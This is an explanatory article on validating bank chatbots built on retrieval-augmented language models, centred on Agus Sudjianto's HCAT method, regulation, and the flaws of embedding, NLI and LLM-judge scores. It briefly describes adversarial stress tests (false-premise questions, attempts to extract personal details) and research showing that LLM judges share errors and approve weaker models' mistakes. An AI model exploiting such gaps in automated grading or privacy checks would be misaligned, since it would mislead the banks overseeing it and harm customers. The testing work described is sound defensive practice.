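# Agus Sudjianto on validating large language models and generative AI in banking

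## Why banks validate models, and what Sudjianto says about generated text

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a credit card, which payments look fraudulent and how much capital to hold against a recession. A wrong model can lose the bank money or harm a customer, so large banks employ people to check each model before and throughout its use. Bankers call this work model validation, and they call the wider system of rules, staff and procedures model risk management. Agus Sudjianto headed model risk at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, until he retired from the bank in 2024. He argues that much of the same discipline can be applied to systems that generate text. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument, in a framework called Human-Calibrated Automated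 Testing (HCAT).

Sudjianto came to banking from engine design. In a podcast interview, GDS Link's *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, he recalls finishing a doctorate in machine learning in the 1990s, finding no jobs in the field and going to Ford to design V6 and V8 engines. Bank of America hired him around 2004 to improve its processes, and he told the bank he knew nothing about banking. He later led quantitative risk there, then became chief model risk officer at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's *Agus Sudjianto*, before moving to Wells Fargo. He compares validating a model to testing an engine, which has to start in a Minnesota winter and run in Death Valley. A validator, he says, should likewise test a model until it fails, then find out how badly and why.

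In 2024 he joined H2O.ai, a company that sells AI software, including tools for testing it, as senior vice-president of risk and technology. He told GDS Link that he had wanted engineers to help him build a product for testing and validating generative AI, which the company planned to release that September. The HCAT paper has five authors, three from H2O.ai and two from Wells Fargo. H2O.ai therefore stood to gain if banks accepted that generated text can be validated, and to gain more if they used the paper's method. He already had a milder tie to the company, since Wells Fargo used its open-source software while he worked there and he spoke at its events. He also took a post at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, where he planned to co-teach a course on model validation. It is unclear whether he still holds both positions in late 2026, and Stanford HAI's page still lists him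 at Wells Fargo.

### What validation involves

In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) describe the routine for validating predictive models, which output a number or a category. They trace model risk to errors in the model and to the use of a correct model for something it wasn't designed to do. A validator starts from the model's business purpose, works out what could go wrong, and sets a measure for each risk and a limit on how much of it the bank will accept.

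Model validation covers conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring. To judge the conceptual soundness of a model that estimates whether a credit card applicant will default, the validator examines its data, choice of inputs and structure, and might find, for instance, that missing incomes distort the estimates. In outcome analysis, the validator checks where the predictions are weak, how reliable they are, and whether a little noise in the inputs changes them substantially. Monitoring continues after launch because applicants and the economy drift away from the data used to build the model. Validators do all three in more depth for riskier models.

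Developers can do some of the checking themselves, and Sudjianto and Zhang want them to start early, but independent staff must then review the work critically. In *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with H2O.ai's chief executive, Sri Ambati, at a company conference in San Francisco in late 2023, Sudjianto said Wells Fargo had one independent validator for every three model developers. The validators had a separate reporting line from the developers, leading to the chief risk officer, who reported to the board, and they could keep a model out of production. Sudjianto criticized companies whose head of "responsible AI" reports to the business that builds and uses the models, which he called a conflict of interest.

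### A question about a late fee

HCAT focuses on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages in a document collection and then has a language model write an answer from them. Suppose a cardholder asks a bank's assistant, "What happens if I pay late?" The bank has split its card agreements and policies into short passages and loaded them into the system. According to one passage, the bank charges $30 when the minimum payment arrives after the due date, but waives the charge for the first late payment in any twelve months.

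The system has to find that passage among thousands, and the customer may not use the same words as the lawyer, who perhaps wrote "delinquency charge". So the system uses a model to turn the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so "pay late" should be near "delinquency charge" and farther from "foreign transaction fee". The system picks the few passages closest to the question and gives them to the language model as context, along with the question. The language model then writes a reply.

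If the reply gives the $30 charge and the waiver, the context supports it. If the reply adds that the bank will refund the charge to anyone who calls within a week, the language model has hallucinated a policy, probably in the same confident tone as the rest. The HCAT paper uses "hallucination" to mean a statement that the context does not support, whereas the word ordinarily covers any false or unsupported statement. If the system had retrieved the agreement for business cards, which has a $40 charge, a reply of "$40" would be faithful to its context but wrong for this customer. Sudjianto and his co-authors therefore assess the relevance of the retrieved passages separately from groundedness, the degree to which the context supports the answer. They also assess completeness, which a reply that omitted the waiver would lack.

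### Why prose is harder to check than a credit score

A bank can check a default model's predictions against whether borrowers eventually paid, but it has no such outcome for checking a generated paragraph about late fees. Sudjianto and colleagues name four difficulties. Customers can phrase a question in endless ways, so nobody can write an exhaustive set of tests. Even a good sample of tests must cover many topics and situations, which makes it hard to produce. Assessing qualities such as truthfulness, relevance and groundedness takes judgment, so one reviewer may pass a reply that omits the fee waiver while another fails it. Finally, banks' existing procedures are designed for models that produce a label or a number, not open text.

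These four problems are arguably two, since the first pair concerns coverage and the second pair concerns measurement. RAG helps much more with coverage, because a fixed document collection limits what the assistant ought to know and can supply material for test questions. It helps only partly with measurement, because a validator can compare the answer with a text but still has to decide what counts as support. A second language model could grade the answers quickly, but the paper argues against this as circular and opaque.

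### What Sudjianto has said, from 2023 on

In May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, staff from ten to fifteen financial institutions, including six of the ten largest US banks, met in New York to discuss large language models. Sudjianto gave one of three short opening talks. TruEra's *Managing the risk of large language models in financial services* (2023) records the discussion that followed under Chatham House rules, so it attributes opinions to the group rather than to individual speakers. Most participants said that their employers had banned ChatGPT except under narrow, supervised conditions. They saw question-answering over a bank's own documents as the first really valuable use, and were reluctant to let customers use a model directly. They considered the danger of a wrong answer low for an expert who checks it before acting, higher for an employee without the relevant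 knowledge, and very high for a customer.

Some attendees were confident they could apply robust controls when they had access to the embeddings. If a vendor withheld the embeddings, validators could only test outputs, which the group thought limited how far they could approve a model for high-stakes work.

Sudjianto described a similar approach at Wells Fargo in the *Fireside Chat* later that year. The bank had blocked public chatbots altogether, a policy he called "a little bit draconian". Internally, it sorted proposals on a grid of uses and users. The uses were classification, document retrieval, retrieval with a written summary, and free generation of content. The users ranged from experts, through novice employees and staff helping a customer, to the customers themselves. The bank limited free generation and, for the near future, ruled out direct use of it by customers. An assistant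 that answers the late-fee question for a call-centre employee was acceptable in principle. He expected far stricter requirements wherever a model affected customers.

The grid reflects Sudjianto's view that language models write well but should not be where a bank keeps its knowledge. His advice was to "ask your database knowledge" and let the model put the result into good English. This is a sensible design rule, but it doesn't fully separate knowledge from writing. The model still carries what it absorbed in training, and the invented refund policy shows how that can end up in a reply even when retrieval has worked perfectly.

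Sudjianto said that bank modellers normally choose the data and control the architecture. With a language model, someone else has already made those decisions, so the bank is left doing "damage control".

In *Singapore Fireside Chat 2023* (Sudjianto and Ambati, 2023), Sudjianto said that Wells Fargo received 1.5 million complaints a month and had to resolve each within ten days. He said employees sent a little over 60 per cent of them to the right department, while a language model sent over 80 per cent correctly. He cited no published test for these figures. Routing complaints is also the easy case for validation, because each complaint has a right department and a validator can count errors much as with any other classifier.

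On harder cases, he was sceptical of the evidence then available. He did not believe claims that one model beat another, because the result depends on the test data and anyone can craft test data to favour a model. He called HELM, Stanford's broad set of language model tests, "good to know, but it's meaningless" for a bank with its own documents and questions. A validator also cannot tell whether a test question was in the training data of a model that somebody else trained. He thought a model of about seven billion parameters, small even then, was enough for rewriting retrieved text. He wanted governments to regulate applications, not the underlying models, and he worried that lobbying by large companies would hurt open-source developers. Ambati, whose company builds on open source, agreed.

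Sudjianto's most ambitious claim in these talks is that the conceptual soundness of a language model comes down to the quality of its embedding, topic by topic. He argues from a familiar example. A statistician who takes the logarithm of income before fitting a regression has, in his terms, embedded it. The claim is persuasive for retrieval, because if the embeddings of late fees and foreign transaction fees overlap, the system will fetch the wrong passage, and a validator can see the overlap. It is less persuasive for the writing stage. In the RAG systems he describes, a small model makes the embeddings for the search and a larger one writes the answer, so a validator who finds the topics well separated still can't tell whether the larger model will add a refund that the documents don't mention.

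In March 2024, Risk.net's *The bank quant who wants to stop GenAI hallucinating* reported that Sudjianto thought he had found a way to validate large language models. It opened with the case of Air Canada, which had recently had to compensate a customer over what its chatbot had offered. A version of the same profile, WatersTechnology's *The bank quant who wants to stop genAI hallucinating*, quotes him as saying that one can interpret a complex language model by understanding how it embeds the body of queries and answers. He sounded more cautious a few months later, when he told GDS Link that interpretability is solved for numerical data in tables but "is still a challenge" for language models. He described generative AI as powerful but "very, very unreliable", and said it was fine for a slide background but needed rigorous testing before anyone used it for a financial or medical decision.

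Few of his public comments on the subject since 2024 are easy to find. His judgments about what language models can and cannot do are about the models of those two years.

### The duty to validate after April 2026

When Sudjianto gave these talks, US banks looked to SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the components of validation.

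In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) from the guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance leaves out, and they keep other kinds of AI in scope. Among a bank's language systems, the guidance therefore covers a conventional classifier that routes complaints but not the late-fee assistant.

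Even for models within its scope, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance is also less strict than Sudjianto about reporting lines. Under it, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", though reviewers should still have enough independence and standing to force a change.

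The exclusion may not last. The OCC said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a June Reuters report that regulators were already raising the subject in routine examinations. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic systems.

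Banks disagree about whether to validate generative AI anyway. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most had skipped validation even under SR 11-7 by classing Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar applications as productivity tools rather than models. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated them by default. The unnamed head of AI at a large global bank told the magazine, "You cannot validate a foundation model." But Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposed in a March 2026 paper that banks formally class both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma withheld the results of the supporting tests as confidential, so outsiders cannot assess that part of the case. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues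 from the regulation itself that banks remain responsible for managing risks that the guidance leaves out.

The two bankers disagree less than they seem to. Sharma concedes that foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath these products, are hard to validate in the traditional sense. They disagree over whether a bank can usefully validate what it builds on top of one. Sudjianto said in Singapore that the danger lies in the application, which puts him closer to Sharma. The HCAT paper narrows the claim further by concentrating on systems that answer from a fixed set of documents. That covers the late-fee assistant well. It covers Copilot, the product the banks have mostly been arguing about, much less well, because employees can ask it to draft or summarise almost anything.

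## Writing the tests and finding weak spots

In HCAT's first two steps, which need no software, a validator defines the system's purpose and scope, then lists the ways it could fail. For the late-fee assistant, the purpose might be to help call-centre employees answer questions about consumer card agreements, with business cards and borrowing advice out of scope. The list of failures would include an invented refund, an omitted waiver, a fee from the wrong agreement, a rude reply and the disclosure of another customer's account number. Sudjianto and colleagues then set out five more steps: write varied tests and stress tests, choose measures that people can inspect, automate the testing, compare the scores with human judgments, and find the weak areas so that the bank can fix or guard against them.

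A fixed document collection makes testing manageable because the bank can list every passage in it. If there are 2,000, a validator can sort them by subject, see which ones the tests have covered, and compare each reply with the passage it should be based on. Nobody can make such a list for a general chatbot. But the collection limits what the test questions are about much more than how they are worded.

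### Assistants that take actions

The method does not carry over directly to agents. Ava, Commerzbank's customer support avatar, can block a credit card or change its limit during a conversation, according to FStech's *Commerzbank launches in-app AI assistant*. A validator can check Ava's explanation of card blocking against a document, but no document shows whether Ava blocked the right card or should have asked first.

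Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, points out that an agent can forecast well and still decide badly. He proposes checking its beliefs, forecasts, decisions and objectives separately. In his portfolio-management example, the agent kept assigning a high probability to a market crisis while markets stayed fairly calm. Investment returns alone might not have revealed this fault. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers, similarly concludes that validators must judge an agent's whole sequence of steps.

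In *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues combine testing of Ava with real-time monitoring, scenario assessment and human oversight. They consider classical validation inadequate for such opaque systems and think systems bought from vendors carry more residual risk. Sudjianto and his co-authors mention monitoring after launch but give no procedure for it.

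### Generating questions from the documents

To write the questions, the validator first turns every passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Clustering works poorly on lists that long, so the validator then compresses them. The HCAT paper suggests doing this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the passages vary most, or UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring passages together. A clustering algorithm then groups the passages into topics, such as late fees, disputes and foreign transactions. The paper suggests K-means, which requires the validator to choose the number of groups in advance, or DBSCAN, which finds dense patches of passages and leaves isolated ones ungrouped.

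The validator next samples passages from every topic, either in proportion to the topic's size or with extra weight for topics that matter more or come up more often. Finally, a language model picks out the main facts in each sampled passage and writes several types of questions. Some require a single fact ("How much is the late fee?"). Others require combining facts from several places or inferring something, such as whether the bank will waive a second late fee in the same year. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions test precision.

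The last step can miss two kinds of questions. The model writes from one sampled passage at a time, so it cannot easily produce a question that needs two passages unless the validator supplies both. The validator also filters the questions by relevance score. If those scores come from the same embeddings the search uses, the filter will tend to remove questions worded very differently from their passage, which are the ones the search is most likely to get wrong.

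### A forerunner on Amazon reviews

Sudjianto had already tried much of this on an easier problem. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that decide whether an Amazon review is positive or negative. K-means sorted the reviews into five topics that closely matched the product categories. The team took ten representative reviews from each topic, avoiding near-duplicates such as "Five stars!" and "five stars!!!". Llama 2, a small open language model from Meta, then wrote about four one-sentence reviews based on each of these 50 reviews, which gave roughly 200 tests. The team ran the process three times and had the model paraphrase every test five times.

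A generated review does not always have the same label as the review it was based on. For example, a negative review of an overpriced toy can produce a sentence praising the toy's quality. The team therefore used Llama 2 to relabel the tests, had people check the labels, and discarded ambiguous cases. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on real reviews held out from training and on tests generated from those reviews.

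| Classifier | Real reviews | Generated tests | Tests plus paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 92.8% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) on word frequencies | 91.7% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| DistilBERT (a small language model) | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| BERT (a larger one) | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

LightGBM was four points behind BERT on real reviews and 21 points behind once the paraphrases were included. Li and colleagues take the drop as evidence of a weakness that doesn't show up in ordinary test data. They are probably partly right, but some of the drop may come from Llama 2's vocabulary. The two weaker classifiers depend on particular words, and Llama 2 uses "engrossing" and "lackluster" more often than Amazon's customers probably do. The results also varied by chance. Logistic regression scored between 83.7% and 89.5% on the three sets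 of about 200 tests, so any one set is a rough measure.

Every test in this experiment had a right answer, positive or negative. Li and colleagues left generated text for later work.

### How many questions a topic needs

Suppose 100 of the bank's 2,000 passages concern payment disputes. A validator who samples 200 questions in proportion gets 10 about disputes. If the assistant fails 10% of dispute questions and failures are independent, the probability that all 10 pass is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, so the validator has about a 35% chance of seeing a perfect score on disputes. With 60 dispute questions, the chance falls to 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.2%. It will be higher in practice if many of the 60 come from the same few passages, because those questions tend to pass or fail together.

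A validator who weights topics by importance can keep the total at 200 questions and give disputes 60 of them, because a wrong answer could make a customer lose the chance to contest a charge. Proportional sampling would take 1,200 questions to include 60 about disputes.

The validator then needs to correct the overall score. If the assistant fails 10% of dispute questions and 2% of the rest, the weighted test will show about 4.4% failures, whereas a proportional one would show 2.4%. The validator can calculate the proportional figure by multiplying each topic's failure rate by its share of the passages and adding the results. Sudjianto and colleagues allow either kind of sampling, but give no rule for setting the weights or the minimum number of questions per topic.

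### Altered inputs, hostile inputs and safety checks

Customers misspell words and use slang, so the validator asks "wat if i pay laet" and checks that the answer stays the same. Hostile inputs contain misleading or contradictory information. A tester might write "Students never pay late fees, so how do I get mine back?" to see whether the assistant accepts the false premise.

Other questions aren't covered by the documents at all. For these, the HCAT paper accepts either a statement that the system doesn't know or an appropriate answer based on the closest relevant information. The second option is risky for a bank, because if a customer asks about a card that isn't in the documents, the closest passage may give the fee for a different card. Systems have also been poor at declining to answer. In the tests reported in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*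 (2026), every configuration rejected fewer than half of the unanswerable questions. Those tests used models such as GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models may do better, but a bank would need to test its own system.

To check for toxicity, the validator uses a classifier that labels each reply safe or offensive. To check for bias, the validator changes a demographic term, such as "man" to "woman", and compares the content and tone of the two answers. If the two answers gave different late fees, that would be a clear failure. Matching answers are weaker evidence of fairness, because few customers state their sex when asking about a fee, and the system could still respond differently to a name or a style of writing.

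To check privacy, testers try to get the system to reveal personal details, and software detects names, addresses and account numbers in its replies. The software cannot determine whether an account number belongs to the person asking.

### Finding failures that an average conceals

Suppose the 200 weighted questions produce 10 failures, distributed as follows.

| Failures | Questions needing one fact | Questions needing several facts | All questions |
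|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 1 of 40 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 60 |
| Other topics | 1 of 100 | 2 of 40 | 3 of 140 |
| All topics | 2 of 140 | 8 of 60 | 10 of 200 |

The assistant passes 95% of the questions overall. Marginal analysis, which splits the results by topic, shows a failure rate of 12% for disputes and 2% elsewhere. Bivariate analysis, which splits them by both topic and question type, shows that the assistant fails 30% of dispute questions that need several facts. The bank could then send those questions to a person while it repairs the system. Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in LightGBM, which scored 84% on generated reviews about toy quality and 73% on those about music.

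Finer splits leave fewer questions in each cell. Six failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 12% to 54%. With 20 topics and four question types, 200 questions would average two or three per cell, and some cells would look bad by chance. A validator should write new questions for a bad cell before concluding that the system is weak there.

### Whether the questions resemble customers' questions

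Questions written from a passage have an answer in it, but customers may ask questions that no passage answers. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a Warsaw university chatbot, comparing 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had written from the faculty's documents with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and could be as short as "Timetable?". Annotators could not match 49% of the students' questions to any single fixed page, often because the answer depended on personal or live data.

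The search systems put the right page among the top five for 82–90% of the generated questions, but for only 53–55% of the student questions that had a matching page. Always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the student questions.

Kucia and Gawlik also say that the generated questions favoured the wrong search system. The system that did best on the generated questions was much slower, and scored 52.7% on student questions against 54.5% for a faster one. That gap is about three questions out of 165, so the slower system was no better on student questions, but there is little evidence that it was worse. The students may have been unusually brief because they were filling in a survey. HCAT's mix of question types and its weighting might narrow the difference between generated and real questions. Its misspelled and out-of-scope inputs cover some of what the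 generated questions lacked, but a validator would still have to guess how often customers send such inputs.

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) got more encouraging results in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, which used four document collections, two of them with real questions from users of company assistants. Search settings ranked in much the same order on generated questions as on human ones. Rankings of language models based on generated questions were unreliable, and systems consistently did worse on the human questions. A bank could therefore use generated questions to decide how many passages to retrieve, but it shouldn't expect the same pass rate on customers' questions.

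Sudjianto and colleagues do not acknowledge this limitation. H2O.ai's course *Evaluating Generative AI Models with H2O Eval Studio* presents generating tests from a client's own documents as an advantage, since nobody has to write questions by hand. Kucia and Gawlik recommend adding 50 to 100 questions from intended users. This is easy for a bank, since the complaints it already receives presumably include many questions in customers' own words.

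Researchers at NatWest start from customers instead of documents. In *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations*, Iglesias, Batra and colleagues (2026) validated a chatbot at a large UK bank by having a language model play customers, using real transcripts and case details. They could make the same customer angry, confused or less fluent in English, and could vary gender, age and nationality. In 750 simulated conversations, departures from the original transcripts caused 24 misclassifications, or 3.2%. The simulated customers were calmer than real ones unless the researchers told them to be angry. The team reports consistent accuracy across demographic groups but does not publish the figures. Unlike HCAT's single questions, this method tests whole conversations, but it needs transcripts that a new service may lack.

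### Passages that no test reaches

The authors concede that inaccurate or overly broad topics can leave parts of the collection untested. K-means might merge a small topic, such as disputes over cancelled subscriptions, into a larger one, and a proportional sample could then miss it. DBSCAN leaves isolated passages out of its clusters, so a validator who samples only within clusters will never pick them.

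Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, measure coverage directly as the share of passages that the search retrieves at least once during the whole test. If the late-fee assistant retrieves three passages per question, 200 questions can reach at most 600 of the 2,000 passages (30%), and fewer if some passages recur. On four financial collections, even thousands of existing questions reached only 13–38% of the passages.

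Choosing each new question to reach new passages achieved half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than choosing questions at random, and exposed distinct search faults earlier. Kim and colleagues did not compare this method with HCAT's, which samples by topic, so it may or may not be better. After an HCAT run, a validator can calculate coverage without judging any answers, and see which dispute passages no question reached. Coverage does not show whether the search retrieved a passage for the right question, so the validator still has to score the results.

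## Scoring answers and detecting hallucinations

A validator who reads the replies to two hundred test questions after every change to the system will soon fall behind. An LLM judge, a language model used to grade answers, could score them in minutes by checking whether the context supports each claim. Sudjianto and colleagues would prefer banks to use simpler scores. Some of these compare embeddings, and others come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that decides whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

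### The case against LLM judges

Their main objection is that using a model as a judge is circular, because the judge may share the misconceptions of the model it grades and so approve its mistakes. Suppose the late-fee assistant invents a refund because many real banks refund late fees on request. A judge with similar training may accept the refund for the same reason. They also object that nobody can see how a judge reaches its grade, which makes it hard for a bank to defend the evaluation to a regulator as conceptually sound.

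Later research supports the worry about shared mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies, so a bank can't solve the problem just by changing vendor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. But those judges compared each answer with their own. A judge of the late-fee assistant can check answers against the card agreement, so its own answer should matter less.

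The objection about opacity also applies to the proposed replacements, because embedding and NLI models are neural networks too. A validator can follow the arithmetic that turns two embeddings into a score, but cannot explain why the network gave those sentences those embeddings. The validator can usefully see which sentence of the reply scored badly and which sentence of the context was closest to it, but a judge that checks claims one at a time can provide much the same information.

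Repeatability is a better argument for the simpler scores. H2O.ai's documentation for Eval Studio, its testing product, marks the embedding-based evaluators as reproducible and the judge-based ones as not, because a judge may grade the same reply differently on two runs. The documentation page *Evaluators* still lists judges for faithfulness, context relevancy and answer relevancy, so H2O.ai evidently doesn't consider its own co-authors' objection decisive. The faithfulness judge splits a reply into claims and calculates the share supported by the context. A reply with the right fee, the right waiver and an invented refund would score two-thirds.

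### Four scores from one measure of similarity

The embedding-based scores all use cosine similarity. If each embedding is an arrow from a common starting point, the cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (||**a**|| ||**b**||)

The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the arrows' lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

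HCAT splits the question, the context and the answer into sentences. To compare two of these texts, it matches each sentence in one with the most similar sentence in the other, then averages the similarity scores.

| Score | For each sentence in the | Find the best match in the | A low score suggests that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevancy | question | context | the search fetched the wrong passages |
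| Groundedness | answer | context | the answer adds something the passages lack |
| Completeness | context | answer | the answer leaves something out |
| Answer relevancy | answer | question | the answer strays from the question |

Most customers ask a question in one sentence, so context relevancy usually depends on the sentence in the context closest to the question. One good passage can then hide two useless ones. To address this, Eval Studio reports two figures, which an older edition of *Evaluators* defines as the maximum and the average over the retrieved passages.

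Answer relevancy measures how similar a reply is to the question, so it can favor unhelpful replies. The reply most similar to "What happens if I pay late?" is a restatement of the question, which tells the customer nothing. A sentence about the waiver is more useful but probably scores lower.

### Reading the weakest sentence

Suppose the assistant writes four sentences about late fees. The first three are accurate and have groundedness scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. The last one invents a refund and scores 0.50. The average is 0.83, so the reply passes Eval Studio's default threshold of 0.75 despite the invented refund. In a longer reply, the false sentence would lower the average even less, since nine sentences at 0.94 and one at 0.50 average 0.90.

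The validator must therefore also check the minimum sentence score. Sudjianto and colleagues say that the lowest-scoring sentence may be a hallucination, but they define the overall score as the average. Eval Studio uses the minimum instead, so this reply would score 0.50 and fail. But Eval Studio then averages these minimums over the whole test before reporting a problem with a model, so a few bad replies can go unreported.

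With the minimum score, a polite reply may also fail because of its greeting, since no card agreement contains anything like "Happy to help!"

### Wrong fees and missing negatives

A sentence can have a close match in the context and still be wrong. "The late fee is $30" in the agreement and "The late fee is $300" in the reply share their topic, structure and nearly all their words. So do "The bank will not waive a second late fee" and the same sentence without "not". Each error lowers the similarity a little, but an accurate paraphrase may lower it further, so no threshold would reliably separate the errors from the paraphrases.

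Deng, Duan and colleagues (*Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, 2025) tested how well embeddings represent numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An embedding model got a question right if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Thirteen models averaged 54%, when guessing would give 50%. This task is harder than noticing that $300 differs from $30, because the model has to compare quantities, but the result shows how little influence a number has on an embedding.

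Marín (2026) explains in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that engineers train embedding models to give related sentences similar embeddings, whether or not the sentences are true. He predicts that embeddings can expose a reply that ignores the context and stays close to the question, or one that brings in foreign content such as an invented institution. They should fail to detect a reply that keeps the right vocabulary and structure but gets the facts wrong.

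To test this on realistic errors, he had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and paired each false answer with a correct one. One question was about the Roth IRA, a US retirement account. The false answer misstated when contributions are taxed and made up employer matching and contribution limits, in the ordinary language of tax rules. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69–78% of pairs, depending on the embedding model. The range was 88–97% on HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. A small NLI model scored only 57.5% on the human errors.

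On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with popular misconceptions, cosine similarity ranked the true answer above the misconception only about 37% of the time.

These tests compare answers with questions, as HCAT's answer relevancy does, and mostly do not use a source document. But Marín also measured how similar the false answers were to the correct ones, which is closer to measuring groundedness. The average similarity ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, and was 0.845 for a later version of the embedding model that Eval Studio uses. If the correct answer were the retrieved passage, a typical false answer would pass the 0.75 threshold. Comparing sentence by sentence might catch more false answers. The sample is small and comes from one person, and Marín did not separately test the effect of dropping a "not".

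A bank has a much simpler remedy for numbers. Eval Studio can check whether a reply contains specific text, so a validator can require every answer about the consumer late fee to include "$30". Somebody has to write a rule for each question, but the rules are easy to understand.

### Distance from the NLI model's boundary

An NLI model ought to notice a missing "not", since its training includes contradictions. HCAT gives it the context as the premise and one sentence of the answer as the hypothesis. The model turns the pair into an embedding **x**, and its final layer calculates a raw score for entailment, called a logit:

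z = **w** · **x** + b

Here **w** is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The points where z = 0 form a boundary, and the signed distance of **x** from the boundary is D = z/||**w**||. Sudjianto and colleagues treat a sentence as grounded if D is positive and as a potential hallucination if D is negative. They convert D to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−D</sup>).

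If z = 3 and ||**w**|| = 2, then D = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Applying the logistic function directly to z would give 0.95. Dividing by ||**w**|| changes the scores but not their ranking, because ||**w**|| is the same for every sentence the model scores. Neither figure is the probability that a reviewer would approve the sentence, so the bank still has to calibrate the result against human labels.

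D can also be positive when the NLI model gives another class a higher probability than entailment. NLI models usually have three logits, one per class. Suppose a sentence gets 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. The standard conversion to probabilities gives entailment 26% and neutral 71%, so the model classifies the sentence as neutral, meaning the context neither entails nor contradicts it. HCAT uses only the entailment logit. With ||**w**|| = 2 again, D is 0.5 and the score is 0.62, so HCAT counts the sentence as grounded. A validator can avoid this by using the probabilities of all three classes.

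### Completeness

Completeness has a more basic flaw. Its formula doesn't use the question, even though Sudjianto and colleagues say that an answer should cover the points in the context that matter to the question. Suppose a customer asks only "How much is the late fee?" and the search returns ten sentences about fees, due dates and interest. The assistant replies "The late fee is $30." If one context sentence matches this reply at 0.90 and the other nine at 0.40, completeness is 0.45. Copying out all ten sentences would score a perfect 1. The paper lets the validator weight important sentences more heavily, which would help, but doesn't explain how to choose the weights.

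The paper adds a second measure of completeness, the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. As an analogy, the context sentences start with equal shares of one tonne of sand, which must be moved so that the answer sentences end up with equal shares. The work of moving sand from one sentence to another is the amount moved times the distance between their embeddings. The Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed, so a low value means that the answer's content closely matches the context's.

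The authors simplify the calculation by replacing the minimum with the average distance over all pairs of sentences. This average is how far the sand moves under one plan, in which every context sentence sends an equal share to every answer sentence. Another plan usually moves it less. For example, suppose the context has two sentences, the fee and the waiver, with a distance of 1 between them, and the answer copies both exactly. The best plan leaves all the sand where it is, so the true distance is 0, but the simplified formula gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

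If the answer copies the fee and omits the waiver, the true distance rises to 0.5, because half the sand has to move. The simplified formula gives (0 + 1)/2, which is also 0.5, so it does not distinguish the complete answer from the one with the omission, although it is meant to detect omissions. A computer can find the true minimum for a few dozen sentences almost instantly, so the shortcut gains little. Even the true distance would penalise the short, correct answer about the fee, because it also takes no account of the question.

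### Comparing the scorers with human judgments

A bank might accept a less transparent scorer if it is more accurate, so the choice depends partly on which scorer agrees best with people. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges were often the most reliable, though they tended to be too generous, and that embedding scores were generally inadequate.

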